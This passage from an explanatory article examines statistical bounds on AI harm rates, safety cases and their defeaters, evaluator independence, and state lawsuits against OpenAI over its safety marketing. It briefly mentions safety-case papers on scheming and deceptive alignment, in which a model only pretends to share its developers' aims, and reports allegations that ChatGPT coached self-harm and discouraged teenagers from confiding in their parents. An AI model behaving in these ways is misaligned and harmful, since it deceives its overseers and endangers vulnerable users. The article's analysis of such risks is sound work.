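| Similarity between prompts | 26 templates with 20 paraphrases each; correlation within a template about 0.1 |
| Upper limit at 95% confidence | 0.57% if the prompts were independent; about 1.1% allowing for the paraphrases |
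| Shift in the odds, if the prompts were independent | 14-fold towards a harm rate of 0.5% rather than 1%; 1.3-fold towards 0.05% rather than 0.1% |
| How often the method exposes a model known to be unsafe | Not measured |
| How often it appears to expose a safe one | Not measured |
| Similarity to real use | Not measured |
| Results on rewordings and unfamiliar attacks | Not measured |

The limit of 0.57% comes from the same calculation as the retailer's 0.1%. To allow for the paraphrases, Kaur wants a statistical model in which prompts from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, which raises the limit to 1.1%. Treating the 520 prompts as 179 independent ones is quicker and would give about 1.7%, but Kaur advises against it for this limit because an effective sample size isn't a real count of trials.

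If the prompts were independent, the developer could write:

> With 95% confidence, this version of the model gives a harmful answer to fewer than 0.57% of prompts like those we tested, as scored by our judge.

A harm rate just under this limit would mean about 5,700 harmful answers in a million such prompts, far more than most readers would expect from the phrase "no harmful output".

The words "as scored by our judge" also matter, because if the judge recognises only 80% of harmful answers, the limit on the true rate rises to about 0.72%.

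If the harm may be too rare to test for, the template requires the developer to admit this and describe the other evidence it relies on.

Most of the entries would take a developer little effort to provide, because it already has the information when it runs the test. Yet in a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials. None of the documents gave enough information to adjust for similar prompts.

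Kaur also wants developers to register, before they test, the kinds of harm, the rates they aim to detect and their decision criteria, so they can't report only a lucky result. Independent bodies would keep some test prompts private so developers couldn't train on them.

### How a safety case joins the evidence

A developer can combine tests, proofs and inspections in a safety case. Suppose the retailer claims that wrong payments will cost it at most €20,000 on an average day. The proof about the payment software limits each refund to €200. The clean result limits wrong decisions to 100 a day, and an inspection confirms that the staff sampled the requests honestly. Multiplying the two limits gives €20,000. The claim needs both the proof and the test because neither limits both the number and the size of wrong payments.

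Safety engineers call a reason to doubt such an argument a "defeater". If 2% of the staff's verdicts could be wrong, the limit on the harm rate rises from 0.1% to 2.1%, and the limit on the daily cost to €420,000. If the bank sometimes pays twice, the €200 limit no longer holds. The retailer has to answer each of these doubts or weaken its conclusion.

Doubts also add up. An official might be 95% confident in the bound on the harm rate, 90% confident that customers still send the same kinds of request, and 95% confident in the assumptions about the payment software. If the argument needs all three, the official may be only 80% confident in the conclusion. A second argument for the same conclusion can restore some confidence, but only if it doesn't rely on the same doubtful assumptions.

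*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case for a company called RobotCorp and lists the defeaters alongside the argument. One defeater, still open, is that nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 target in the case's main claim or assessed how confident RobotCorp could be of meeting it.

Even a small doubt about the argument matters a lot when the target is that low. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument is badly wrong, and that the risk in that case is one in ten. The overall risk is then about 11 in 10,000, even if the argument, when correct, proves that the target has been met.

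The paper cautions that an open defeater doesn't mean the case will fail. Many of the listed defeaters would be fatal to an argument based only on the AI's inability to cause harm, but they matter less here because RobotCorp also relies on controls and other safeguards. DeepMind's scheming case, which the paper builds on, relied on inability alone.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for each doubt, the assumptions behind it and how much damage it could do. This is most useful for doubts that a developer has dismissed, because reviewers can check the developer's reasoning and reopen the question when circumstances change. The paper also warns that people can manipulate numerical measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour. The 80% above could easily become 90% if the official guessed slightly more optimistically.

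Kaur suggests a stricter check, which would require researchers to calculate the most that each piece of evidence could shift the odds. A safety case would be unsound if its stated confidence were higher than all its evidence combined could justify. Kaur isn't sure this would work for cases that mix numbers with qualitative arguments, and nobody has yet worked out how to combine the limits for separate pieces of evidence.

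*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) argues that writers of safety cases for frontier AI have more to learn from industries that have long used them. The paper applies those industries' methods to a case about weapons-related capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. These methods should help expose weak arguments, but they can't supply missing evidence about what a model would do outside its tests.

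### Who chooses and pays the assessor

A developer that can choose its assessor may be able to get a passing result without influencing anyone. Suppose five honest assessors each have an independent 30% chance of passing a borderline model. A developer that asked all five would have an 83% chance of getting at least one pass, and could publish only that result.

Who pays the evaluators is a separate problem. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators at Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

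The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in them. The check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator owned by a competitor of the company it evaluates must disclose this, but the rules don't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Donors to an evaluator can also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

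*Frontier AI Auditing* had already proposed remedies for some of these problems, including mandatory disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. Bak-Coleman's hardest objection is that evaluators who hope for future access have a reason to go easy on the developer, which disclosure doesn't remove.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would take the choice of auditor away from developers. Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would fund the system through fees.

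Assigning auditors to developers would do more for independence than adding disclosure rules, because an auditor's next job would no longer depend on pleasing the developer. But a developer with something to hide could decline to take part unless customers or regulators insisted on an audit. An assigned auditor would still need enough access to find a problem.

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a proposal about government assessors. A presidential order in June had created a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. Models above a classified threshold become "covered frontier models", and the government asks participating developers for access up to 30 days before they first release these models to trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and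 decides which models meet it.

Liu, who wrote the proposal, objects that nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. Liu wants federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory to assess the models, because these centres don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and the government's standards institute, NIST, would publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners.

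The proposal separates the assessors more clearly from the developers than from the government. The centres already work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency. The centres may well catch technical errors, but they have some reason to avoid embarrassing their sponsor.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's 2026 article compares a wider range of schemes, from private organisations that certify models against specific claims to a government body that approves them before release. It warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most important risks or protect AI companies more than the public. That could happen, for example, if a certificate from a lenient assessor became a defence in court.

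### When "safe" is a sales claim

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated the suits, used the same lawyers and repeated large passages word for word.

The states' main allegation is that OpenAI broke consumer-protection laws by marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing, according to *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa alleges in its suit that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT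 sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have shared with it.

Florida had brought the first such case by a state in June. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings. In November, California filed a suit that also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

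Readers can't answer any of the eight questions from the word "safe" in an advertisement. Deception cases generally depend on what ordinary customers would take a statement to mean, and most customers don't take "safe" to mean a bound on an average rate. A developer could therefore publish accurate test results in a technical report and still mislead people with its advertising.

OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and works with outside experts who review the model's behaviour. Levy reports that it also said nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or getting things done, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it.

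Both figures could be true while a minority of users come to harm. If one teenager in 50 spent five hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent nine minutes, the average would still be below 15 minutes. The states are suing partly over what happens to vulnerable users, so these averages don't rebut their allegations, but they still have to prove that OpenAI's statements were deceptive.
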